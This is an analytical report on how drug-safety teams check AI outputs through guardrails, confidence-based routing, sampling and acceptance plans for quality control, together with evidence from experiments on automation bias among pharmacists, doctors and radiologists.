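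The second check searches the Japanese source and the English translation for drug names and adverse events, using GSK's drug dictionary and MedDRA, and raises an alarm when a term appears in one text but not the other. It uses no confidence score. In a live system, any mismatch would remove the case from the standard process so that software or a person could correct it. In a random sample of 20 of the 210 cases, this check caught every drug name that the model had invented. That is encouraging, but the sample is small for a check meant to ensure that an error never happens. Even if each of the 20 cases had contained one invented name, catching all 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

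The mismatch check missed some misspelled drug names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same translation. It would also pass a narrative that swapped the suspect medicine with another medicine the patient was taking, because both names would be in both texts. For adverse events, it often found unmatched terms even in the existing human translations, perhaps because people describe symptoms in ordinary words. If every such mismatch triggered a review, reviewers would get many false alarms.

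The third guardrail measures the model's uncertainty about each token using entropy, which is low when one candidate has nearly all the probability and high when many candidates share it. The system then highlights the most uncertain tokens in a translation, with the strongest colour for the top 1%. Because the highlighting is relative, even a perfect translation would have some highlighted tokens.

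Hakim and colleagues averaged the entropy over each case and compared it with the experts' verdicts. Clinically accurate translations had significantly higher uncertainty than inaccurate ones. They suggest that the model may have been most confident where it was most likely to be wrong, but still consider entropy a potentially useful signal. On this evidence, a company that sent the most uncertain cases to reviewers would have sent the better translations and let the worse ones through without review. Highlighting single words may work better than averaging over a case, but the only evidence for that is one illustrated example.

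A newer model did no better when prompted to reconsider its uncertain decisions. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini decide which research papers belonged in eight reviews of drug classes. Whenever the model reported less than high confidence or used words such as "borderline", the system gave it more information and prompted it to reconsider. This happened for 22.2% of papers, and the model never changed its decision. Their conclusion that current language models can't do their own triage seems too strong, at least for routing to people. The same model did the second review, so the test doesn't show whether a human would have found more errors among the flagged papers than among the others.

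Uncertainty from a separate, smaller classifier worked slightly better. Giving the language model extra information only on papers where this classifier's uncertainty was high produced the highest average recall of the five set-ups, 0.92, but the model's recall was already close to that without the extra information.

### Cases that go to a person whatever the score

For some cases, an error would be so serious that the threshold is practically 1. Reports of deaths are the obvious example, and a company might add reports of birth defects or any report about a newly launched medicine. CIOMS wants at least one manual step, with a human fully in control of the final output, when the risks are unacceptably high or the case is complex or ambiguous.

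Such a rule needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the output it is meant to check. If the rule sends every case with "death" in the outcome field to a person, and the software misreads "we lost her in June" as a missed appointment, the rule won't apply to that case. Stricter thresholds for high-risk cases have the same weakness if the software also decides which cases are high-risk. A safer design would also search the original message for a broad list of words and phrases, much as the GSK mismatch check goes back to the source text, even though this would cause some false alarms.

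### Scores built from reviewers' past decisions

Oni and colleagues calculated a score from how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions, instead of using the model's own confidence. Their task was classifying cancer treatment rather than processing safety reports. Patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, often receive one combination of drugs after another, and researchers group these into "lines of therapy". GPT-5-mini classified whether each change of drugs began a new line, and made 56 errors in 780 decisions.

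The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of decision. Switches to a different drug class made up 62.6% of the changes but only 5.4% of the errors. Changes involving a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of the total but about a third of the errors, because the records often didn't state why the patient had the transplant.

The method groups similar changes and counts how many of the model's decisions of each kind clinicians have reviewed and how many they have overturned. Early on there are few reviews to count, so it also uses a starting estimate, π, based on how consistently clinicians decide such changes. The estimated chance that a decision is wrong is:

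(number overturned + 4π) ÷ (number reviewed + 4)

If clinicians have reviewed 16 decisions of one kind and overturned one, and π is 0.25, the result is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, so a decision of that kind gets a score of 0.90. A patient's score is the product of the scores for all their treatment changes. Clinicians review the seven patients with the lowest scores. Their decisions update the counts and the instructions to the model, and the process repeats.

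Oni and colleagues ran simulations based on 136 patients whom clinicians had already classified, and measured how much review was needed to reduce residual error to 5%. Residual error here means the share of all patients who had at least one wrong decision and were not reviewed.

| How the system chose patients for review | Share reviewed to reach 5% residual error |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 81.9% |
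| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Lowest score from past clinician decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of which patients had errors | 29.8% |

These figures rely on hindsight because they are based on when the true error reached 5%, which a working team would not know. The team would have to decide when to stop using an estimate. The estimated error fell to 5% after a median of 56% of patients had been reviewed with the new method, compared with 84% with stated confidence. In practice, the saving over stated confidence may therefore be larger than the table suggests, but the workload is also larger.

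The more serious limitation is that the simulation treats every reviewer's decision as right, so *d* is 1. About 31% of unreviewed patients had at least one wrong decision early in the random-review simulation. If 25 patients in every 100 had errors that reached a reviewer, and the reviewer missed the errors in a fifth of those patients, five more patients would keep their errors and residual error would double to about 10%. Missed errors would also count as confirmations, so the method's confidence would gradually rise for the decisions that reviewers were getting wrong. The simulated groups of 100 patients all came from the same 136, so they show little about how the method would perform on other patients.

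Still, the idea could suit MedDRA coding, where companies have years of corrections on file. If reviewers have often changed "skin discolouration" to "jaundice" for phrases like "went yellow", then the next time the model codes such a phrase as "skin discolouration", that code could go to a person however confident the model is. The method would need its own test on safety reports.

### Routing safety reports in practice

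At Lareb, the Dutch national centre that collects reports of side effects, assessors sort incoming reports by hand into "cases", which need in-depth clinical review, and "non-cases", which staff can code and store without it. Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the assessors' choice, as described in *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization*. Lareb's sorting is meant to find safety signals, whereas a drug company processes cases to prepare reports for a regulator.

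The dataset contained 49,928 reports from 2019 to 2022, excluding vaccine reports, and 36.5% of them were cases. The model combined 100 decision trees and used 175 features, including the drug, the patient's age, the seriousness of the reaction and the length of the free text. Its AUC was 0.921 on reports held back for testing. Lareb's earlier model had an AUC of 0.75, but it used a different definition of a case.

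At the threshold that Lieber and colleagues chose, accuracy was 84.8%, precision 89.3% and recall 86.4%. Given the mix of reports, these figures are consistent only if precision and recall are for identifying non-cases. On that reading, 365 of every 1,000 reports need clinical review. The model finds about 299 of them and misses about 66 (18%), which would go straight into the database. It also sends reviewers about 86 reports that don't need review.

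The threshold maximised Youden's index, which adds the share of cases found to the share of non-cases found and subtracts 1. This gives the two shares equal weight, although for Lareb a missed case is presumably worse than an unnecessary review. With a lower threshold, reviewers would find more cases but have more work. Lieber and colleagues suggest that the centre could also adjust the threshold to its workload, reviewing only the most likely cases when reports increase and staff numbers don't. That would keep the queue manageable, but more cases would go unreviewed at the busiest times, possibly when a new problem was causing the increase in reports.

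The model's results may also somewhat overstate how well it would perform on new reports. Text length was one of its most important features, and the text includes follow-up information, which Lareb requests more often for interesting cases. A long text may therefore partly reflect an assessor's earlier interest in the report. The model would have less information about a new report because nobody has requested follow-up yet. Lieber and colleagues recommend using the model to decide which reports assessors read first, and say that the reports still need clinical review.

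CIOMS describes a regulatory agency that uses software to detect duplicate reports. The software compares incoming reports with the agency's database, groups pairs that score above a validated threshold, picks the most representative report in each group and flags the rest as duplicates. About 8,000 reports arrive each day, too many for people to confirm the results. Medical reviewers can examine a group when they assess a series of cases, but the agency did not yet have a solid quality assurance plan for the software's routine use. An early version, which the agency has since refined, found 77% of known duplicate pairs in one set of reports and 13% in another, with precision of at least 95% in both.

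CIOMS accepts that a drug company could start with a high level of human review and reduce it as evidence of good performance builds up. Pharma Focus Europe's *Why AI Is Changing What Good Validation Looks Like*, a trade press article, suggests that after twelve months of dependable results a company might check only the low-confidence extractions, but adds that regulators haven't confirmed they would accept this. Twelve months of few corrections could also mean that reviewers had stopped noticing errors. And once people see only low-confidence fields, the company won't learn about mistakes in high-confidence fields unless someone also checks a sample of them. According to *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, the software in Canada's injury surveillance programme flags low-confidence codes for manual review and selects other coded cases at random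 for a quality check.

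## Checking every case or only a sample

A company can check a random sample of the outputs that skipped review. It can also do quality control (QC) on a sample of finished cases instead of checking every one. Either way, what it can conclude depends on which cases it picks and how many.

### Which cases to check

Full QC covers every case, but it doesn't have to cover every field. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a team that checked the data critical to the trial's main efficacy analysis for all 486 patients and handled supporting data separately. A drug safety team could check the receipt date, the events and their seriousness on every case, and the patient's height on only a few.

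In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate is a fair estimate of the overall rate. But reviewers spend most of their time on cases where a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm. Suppose a company receives 10,000 cases in a month and its software labels 6,000 of them non-serious, 30 of them wrongly. A random sample of 500 from all 10,000 would include one or two of the 30 on average, and would include none about one time in five.

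The company can improve its chances by sampling more of the riskier cases. If it takes all 500 from the non-serious cases, the chance of drawing none of the 30 wrongly labelled ones falls to about 7%. It could also search the original messages for words such as "hospital" or "admitted". Suppose this search finds 600 of the non-serious cases, including 24 of the 30 wrong ones. If people check 400 of those 600 and 100 of the other 5,400, they should find about 16 wrong labels in the first group and probably none in the second.

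The company can't then report an error rate of 16 in 500, or 3.2%, because it looked where errors were most likely. It has to weight each group by its size:

estimated error rate = Σ (*N*ₕ ÷ *N*) × (*x*ₕ ÷ *n*ₕ)

Here *N*ₕ is the number of cases in group *h*, *N* is the total, and *x*ₕ is the number of errors among the *n*ₕ cases checked. The result is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0%, or 0.4%, which is close to the true 0.5%. But the zero for the second group is uncertain, because finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%, or about 160 serious cases among the 5,400. A message saying "they kept her in for four nights" would be in that group, because it doesn't contain the word "hospital". CIOMS warns of a similar problem with test data, where a rule for finding more of the rare items may leave out the ones hardest for the software to recognise, so recall looks better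 than it is.

Past mistakes can guide the weighting too. *Using Statistical Modeling for Enhanced and Flexible Pharmacovigilance Audit Risk Assessment* describes a statistical model that Roche uses to decide which of its local affiliates to audit. One input is the number of errors that an earlier review of a case missed and a later quality review caught. A company could use the same figure to choose cases for QC, checking more from the offices or report types where first reviewers miss the most errors. CIOMS also suggests running an independent model alongside the main one. Reviewers could look first at cases where the two disagree, but they would still need a random sample to find mistakes that both models make.

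After a change to the system, CIOMS wants human checks to focus on what changed. If an update alters how the software reads handwritten forms, and these make up 2% of cases, a random sample of 300 cases would contain about six. Checking 300 handwritten forms would test the update far better. *Validating Intelligent Automation Systems in Pharmacovigilance* (Huysentruyt, Kjoersvik and colleagues, 2021), an article by drug company staff, recommends treating a retrained model as new and independent of earlier versions. On that view, a year of clean samples from the old version can't justify light checking of its replacement.

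### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a company checks 300 cases chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For a clean sample of *n* cases:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a sample of 300 cases contains no flawed ones, the upper limit on the share of flawed cases is about 1%. For a company that processes 100,000 cases a year, this means about 1,000 could still be flawed. The percentage limit is roughly the same whether the company processes 10,000 cases a year or a million.

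A limit of 1% may be good enough for minor details, but it is far too loose for missed deaths. If 100 of 100,000 cases have a grave error, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them 74% of the time.

The sample has to grow quickly as the errors become rarer:

| Flawed cases among 100,000 | Cases to check for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
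| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

At the bottom of the table, sampling is almost the same as full QC. For errors this rare and serious, a company would do better to check every case in the group where they can occur. All these figures assume that the checker recognises every error in the sample. If checkers miss a fifth of the errors, the upper limit for 300 apparently clean cases rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

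### Setting a pass mark

With acceptance sampling, a company checks a fixed number of cases from a batch, such as a week's cases, and accepts the whole batch if the number of flawed cases found is no higher than a limit set in advance. If the batch fails, people can recheck all of it.

A pass mark of zero fails many good batches. For large batches, the table compares it with using a larger sample and a pass mark of three.

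| True error rate in the batch | Chance of passing: 300 checked, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 775 checked, up to three errors allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

Both plans stop 95% of batches with a 1% error rate. But if the company accepts an error rate of 0.2%, the smaller sample will send 45% of batches at that rate for a needless recheck, compared with 7% for the larger one. If a batch has several thousand cases, avoiding those rechecks could easily save more work than the extra 475 checks add.

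China's monitoring of life-threatening complications in pregnancy has preset limits of this kind. According to *The national maternal near miss surveillance in China*, a hospital must re-examine all its data if it has missed more than 5% of pregnancy complications or more than 1% of maternal deaths. The stricter limit for deaths makes sense, but a hospital with fewer than 100 deaths to report will exceed it by missing one.

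It is hard to say where such limits should come from. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* describes audits in a US network of clinical trials. The trial sites asked for a pass mark, but the audit team thought it was too early to set one because there was no good evidence to base it on. The team instead compared the sites and investigated any whose error rate fell outside the 95% confidence interval for all audits in the trial. A drug company could compare languages or report sources in the same way, but this would miss a fault that affected all of them equally, which a software update could easily cause.

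### Correcting errors outside the sample

Sampling measures quality but does little to improve it directly. Let *s* be the share of cases that people check, *e* the error rate before checking and *d* the detection rate. If they correct only the errors they find:

residual error = *e* × (1 − *s* × *d*)

If 1,000 of 100,000 cases are flawed, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and correcting those leaves about 997. Even if reviewers check a random 10,000 cases and catch 80% of the flawed ones in that sample, about 920 flawed cases remain overall.

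A company can correct more errors by finding out why one happened and searching for others like it. In the US trials network, the audit team did this whenever an error seemed systematic, and applied the correction throughout the database. Huysentruyt and colleagues warn that fully automated systems may make systemic errors instead of random ones. Systemic errors are dangerous, but finding one in a sample is more informative than finding a typist's slip, because it can lead to others. If the software classifies "kept her in" as non-serious once, it has probably done so before, and a text search can find the other cases.

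### Reducing review and restoring it

Under the staged approach in the CIOMS report, a company starts with heavy review and can ease it once the system has met indicators set in advance and experts are satisfied with the outputs they sample. It can gradually check less often, check fewer cases or check each case in less depth. It should document beforehand what would justify less QC and what would require more. CIOMS leaves the numbers to the company.

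It matters whether the company measures these indicators before or after people correct the model's output. Huysentruyt and colleagues recommend measuring the model's performance before correction. Suppose finished cases have an error rate of 1%, which looks low enough to justify reducing review. If reviewers are catching 80% of the model's errors, its own error rate is 5%, and the rate in finished cases will rise towards 5% as the company withdraws reviewers.

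Huysentruyt and colleagues propose a monitoring plan with set intervals, metrics and thresholds, and with triggers for retraining, such as poor results for three periods in a row. Waiting for three poor results avoids retraining because of one unlucky sample, but it would be much too slow as a rule for restoring human review. If the software has become worse and each monthly sample has a 50% chance of revealing this, it will take 14 months on average to get three poor results in a row. A company could restore full review after the first poor result and decide about retraining later.

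Even that may be too late for some cases. Say a company receives 200 cases a day that its software labels non-serious, and people check ten of those each day. After an update, 1% of these labels are wrong. On average, the checkers will first see a wrong label after ten days, and they need 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing one. By day 30, about 60 serious cases will have been put in the 90-day queue, and about half of them will already have missed the 15-day deadline. With full QC, people would see about two wrong labels a day, so they would probably notice the problem on the first or second day.

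The CIOMS remedy of reviewing every case labelled non-serious is well targeted, because that group contains every serious case the software missed. People don't need to review the cases it marked serious. The company should also review cases from before the discovery. It makes sense to start with those approaching day 15, because the company can still report them to the regulator on time.

Full review can continue indefinitely or until performance is back within the agreed limits. The company needs a new sample from the repaired system to show that performance has recovered, because the earlier error-free results now provide little evidence. About 300 error-free non-serious cases would support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 would support 0.1%. If repairs don't work or cost too much, CIOMS raises the option of withdrawing the system.

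*Safety of a fixed-dose combination of artesunate and amodiaquine* describes a simple version of this approach for manual records, used in a study of a malaria treatment in Côte d'Ivoire. The team checked about 10% of record forms at each health centre against the patient registry, and increased the share when they found inconsistencies.

### QC at drug companies

Companies' public accounts of their QC can be hard to compare. In *Drug Discovery and Development*, Trinks, who works for the contractor IQVIA, estimates that QC now changes data in about one case in ten, and describes a future in which AI reduces this to one in a hundred. At the current rate, 90% of cases need no change. If each flawed case has one wrong field out of 69, the average number extracted in the GPT-4 test, about 99.9% of fields are right. A company could truthfully report 90% or 99.9% for the same work, so an error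 limit means little unless it specifies whether it counts cases or fields.

The drugmaker Boehringer Ingelheim chose case intake as an early use of AI partly because human review can easily control it, according to one of its staff in Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Applying AI in patient safety use cases*. That is a reason to check the output, but it doesn't determine how much to check. Research practice offers limited help with that question, because *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a systematic review, found very few reports of teams using process control (monitoring an error rate over time and acting when it drifts).

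CIOMS gives more detail about a translation assistant that a drug company and its vendor launched in 2021. The vendor handled reports in 16 languages from 32 countries, and translation into English took about half the effort of processing foreign-language reports. The team began with Portuguese and later added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. A human translator checks every translation, and the system regularly uses their edits to improve the model. In the Portuguese pilot, the assistant cut translation effort by about 30% even with this full check.

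By the time of the CIOMS report, fewer than 10% of translations needed correction. The vendor's translators were still checking all of them, but the team was considering checking only a sample, with its size depending on the language. Suppose 800 of 10,000 translations (8%) need correction. If translators check one in ten, they will see about 80 of the 800, and about 720 will go through uncorrected.

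Whether this is acceptable depends on the kind of corrections, and CIOMS doesn't distinguish changes of style from corrections to a wrong dose. The team monitors quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. But BLEU is poor at detecting serious errors. If the software turns "did not recover" into "did recover", the score barely changes because nearly all the words in a long narrative still match. Before reducing the checks, the team would need to sort past edits by how much harm the original mistake could have done.

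The sample would also need enough cases in each language. Splitting 300 clean translations equally among the six languages would leave only 50 for each, and the upper limit on the error rate for any one language would be nearly 6%. Each model update would require new samples. Because the model learns from translators' edits, checking fewer translations would also give it less to learn from.

The drug company also checks a sample of the vendor's finished intake work, including the translations. This extra check is worth keeping because CIOMS overstates what full QC can do when it says that full QC would immediately detect and correct any translation failure. CIOMS acknowledges elsewhere in its report that human review doesn't guarantee accuracy.

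### A regulator's duplicate finder

The regulatory agency that uses software to flag duplicate reports does much less human checking in routine use. By 30 July 2025, the software had screened more than 30 million reports. Before the software was approved, medical reviewers labelled duplicates in a set of 2,300 reports, and it outperformed the agency's existing methods. But at the time of the CIOMS report, the agency lacked a solid quality assurance plan and hadn't fully assigned the roles for routine use.

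Volume seems to explain the difference between the two systems better than harm does. The vendor already employed translators who could check every text, whereas people can't confirm the results for 8,000 reports a day. Reviewers could still check a sample. If they checked ten randomly chosen duplicate flags a day, they would have 300 in a month. If 15 of these were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

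Missed duplicates are much harder to sample. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a duplicate, a random pair of reports has a one in 10 million chance of being a match, so checking random pairs would find almost none. Reviewers could instead choose random reports and search the database for duplicates of each one. They could also check pairs that scored just below the software's threshold, although this would miss duplicates with very low scores. The agency can rerun the software on the 2,300 labelled reports after each change, but Huysentruyt and colleagues recommend updating test data frequently so that it keeps resembling current reports.

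The agency plans periodic audits, possibly using the checks that medical reviewers make when they examine a series of cases. These checks add little work because the reviewers are already reading the reports. But reviewers don't choose a series at random, and reports about a drug that nobody is investigating may never be checked. If the software wrongly marks two separate reports about such a drug as duplicates, one of them will drop out of the agency's statistical search for safety signals once that search uses the software's results. According to CIOMS, the effect of duplicate removal on this search had not yet been studied.

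## Do reviewers accept wrong machine suggestions?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed, for illustration, that reviewers catch 80% of the machine errors they see. CIOMS finds that pharmacovigilance has limited experience testing how people and AI perform together, and direct experiments on drug safety staff are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from pharmacists checking pills, doctors diagnosing written cases and radiologists reading mammograms. In these experiments, the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could measure how people responded to them.

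### Pharmacists checking pills against a picture

The closest match to checking a field against its source is a mock pharmacy task in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Thirty US pharmacists compared a reference picture of the prescribed medicine with a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle. They had to accept the bottle if the pills matched and reject it if they didn't. Each pharmacist did 100 of these tasks alone and 100 with AI advice, and the order of the two sets was randomized.

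Half of the pharmacists saw ticks and crosses for four features of the pill, such as its colour and shape. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence, based on 50 predictions for each photograph.

The AI normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. At that rate, each pharmacist would have had to check more than a thousand bottles to see 18 wrong suggestions, so Lester and colleagues chose photographs that the AI identified correctly only 79% of the time. It misidentified 21 of the 100 pills, but in three of those tasks the pill was wrong and the AI still correctly advised rejecting it. That left 18 wrong suggestions. The table shows the share of decisions that the pharmacists got right.

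| Advice from the AI | Pharmacists alone | With ticks and crosses | With confidence chart added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject a wrong pill (22 tasks) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept a right pill (60 tasks) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a right pill (16 tasks) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept a wrong pill (2 tasks) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Wrong advice to reject a good bottle clearly led pharmacists to reject more of them. Pharmacists working alone rejected 5.4% of good bottles, while those who saw only ticks and crosses rejected 18.8% when the AI wrongly advised it. These errors are false alarms, which in a pharmacy usually lead to a second check. Accepting a wrong pill on the AI's advice is the mistake most like accepting a wrong case field, but the trial had only two tasks of that kind.

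Each group had 15 pharmacists, and the 83.3% and 76.7% in the last row are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. A difference of two decisions can't support Lester and colleagues' conclusion that displaying uncertainty "acted as a safeguard" against this kind of bad advice. It's also unclear whether the wrong advice did any harm here, since pharmacists working alone accepted 18.8% of wrong pills.

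The better argument for the chart comes from tasks in which the advice was right. Over 100 tasks, pharmacists with the chart accepted about 1.2 wrong pills, compared with 2.3 for those with only ticks and crosses and 4.5 for pharmacists alone. They also rejected about two more good bottles than the group without the chart, which is probably a good trade in a pharmacy. However, the chart group was younger, with an average age of 36 compared with 43, and included one pharmacist with more than 20 years of experience, compared with five. In groups of 15, these differences could explain some of the result.

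Across all 18 wrong suggestions, pharmacists overruled about 81% without the chart and 86% with it. These rates are close to the 80% in the earlier examples, but 16 of the 18 wrong suggestions were false alarms, so the rates provide little evidence of how often people catch a wrong value that the software presents as right.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment, using webcam recordings of where the pharmacists looked. When AI output was available, it drew 19% to 26% of their fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot). They looked at the photograph of the filled bottle as often as before, and spent longer on both pictures when the advice was wrong. So these pharmacists kept checking, and advice that conflicted with the pictures seems to have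 made them look harder.

The chart's effect on their speed is less clear, because two findings are hard to reconcile. Lester and colleagues report that pharmacists with the chart decided a quarter of a second to two seconds faster than those without it. Tsai and colleagues found that displaying uncertainty increased the time spent looking at the pictures.

### Language model advice with planted errors

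*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for half of the doctors.

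Doctors given the error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed one.

These averages understate the effect, because half of the cases in the flawed set had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice got about 62% of the other diagnoses right. Consulting the model was also optional, and only about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The effect was probably even larger among doctors who read a wrong recommendation.

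Nobody in the trial worked without AI, however, so part of the gap could be help that the control group got from good advice. We can't tell how far the wrong advice pushed doctors below their unaided level. The trial also had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course protected doctors, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors in to test whether doctors would notice them.

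*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. Correct recommendations helped them a great deal.

### Wrong and missing marks on mammograms

Earlier work on mammograms found much larger differences. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were all right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

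| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Bad advice alone may not explain the table's fall from 80% to 20%, because the table compares mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, and the right suggestions may have raised the first column. People are also easier to sway on a rating than on a patient's date of birth. Sánchez adds that the readings had no clinical consequences and that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

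In these experiments, people saw a wrong suggestion and had to reject it. Following a wrong suggestion is a commission error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) contrasts this with an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. In case processing, an example would be a reviewer missing the mother's fall, which is in the email but not on the form.

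A study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and published in July 2026 tested omission errors directly, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final analysis. In those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% alone and 39% with the tool.

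This is stronger evidence of harm than the 2023 figures because the same people also read the same cases without help. Readers apparently overlooked a cancer more easily when the AI left it unmarked than when they had no AI. They also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47, but that change seems too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

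False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the pharmacy. In the 14 cancer-free cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% when they worked alone. Low suspicion scores beside the marks may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three areas, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had flagged something on it when working alone, but only two did with the tool. If the low scores were the reason, a displayed score can make people less suspicious as well as more cautious, and it could do the same on a case form when the software is wrong.

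The study was a small pilot, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. Every reader worked without the tool first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison, but neither would easily explain why readers got worse on the cancers that the tool missed and better on its false alarms.

### Why people go along with a wrong suggestion

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value already seen. If the field for the onset of jaundice is empty, the reviewer has to read the daughter's email and work out a date. If the field already shows 25 May, which is only a day off, the reviewer just has to decide whether that date is reasonable. Reviewers are therefore less likely to correct an error that is close to the truth. Elnaeem (2026) similarly argues in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* that mistakes in automated ultrasound measurements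 are dangerous because the numbers look plausible.

The effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way. This matters for quality control because the checker usually sees a form that a colleague has already approved, so a wrong entry suggested by the machine also carries that colleague's approval.

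People also learn to trust a system that is usually right. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which was meant to establish the system's credibility. Case reviewers would have a similar start in ordinary work. If 3.5% of entries are wrong, as the correction rate in the GPT-4 test might suggest, and errors are independent, there is a 70% chance that the first ten entries a reviewer checks will all be right. After a few months, the reviewer will have seen thousands of correct entries. It is reasonable to trust the next one, but experience with good software may therefore make people worse at catching its mistakes.

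Time pressure probably makes this worse. According to van Zyl, reviews from 2025 confirm that automation bias is more common when people must decide quickly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which systematically biased AI predictions made clinicians less accurate. In an editorial accompanying the study, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect the usual time pressures of clinical work to compound such errors. In the GPT-4 test, a case with pre-filled fields took about 31 minutes, which would leave about 27 seconds for each of the 69 entries even if the reviewer did nothing but check them.

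The effort of making a correction also affects whether people make one, as Beck and colleagues found when people checked pre-filled emissions figures. A reviewer can accept a suggested MedDRA code with one click, but one who suspects it is wrong may have to search the dictionary, choose another term and type a reason.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In research on visual search, the tendency to miss rare targets more often than frequent ones goes by the name of the low-prevalence effect.

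A simple calculation shows how it could arise in case review. Suppose that something looks slightly odd to the reviewer in 80% of wrong entries and 10% of right ones. The chance that an odd-looking entry is really wrong depends on the machine's error rate, *e*:

chance that an odd-looking entry is wrong = 0.8*e* ÷ (0.8*e* + 0.1 × (1 − *e*))

If 20% of entries are wrong, an entry that looks odd has a 67% chance of being wrong, so it makes sense to check it against the email. If only 2% are wrong, the chance falls to 14%, and about six out of seven such checks will find nothing. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing is likely to need stronger grounds for doubt before checking again, which lowers the detection rate even though the reviewer's eyesight and knowledge haven't changed. People may also stop reading sooner when they seldom find anything.

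This makes it hard to predict from the experiments how case reviewers will perform. Wrong suggestions made up 18% of the pharmacists' tasks, 30% of the mammograms after the first ten in the 2023 experiment, 47% of the cases in the 2026 study and half of the cases for the Pakistani doctors who received flawed advice. In the GPT-4 test, by contrast, reviewers changed 3.5% of entries. If the low-prevalence effect holds for typed fields, case reviewers could miss a larger share of errors than the people in these experiments did.

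Reviewers might also catch more errors in real cases than in studies, because researchers tend to pick difficult material. Lester and colleagues took many of their examples from medicines that the AI had confused with others, and pharmacists working alone accepted nearly one in five of the wrong pills. It should be much easier to notice that a case form gives the patient's age as 17 when the email gives it as 71. I know of no good way to weigh these two influences without measuring the detection rate on real cases.

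### When reviewers turn the machine down

People can also trust a machine too little. The magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

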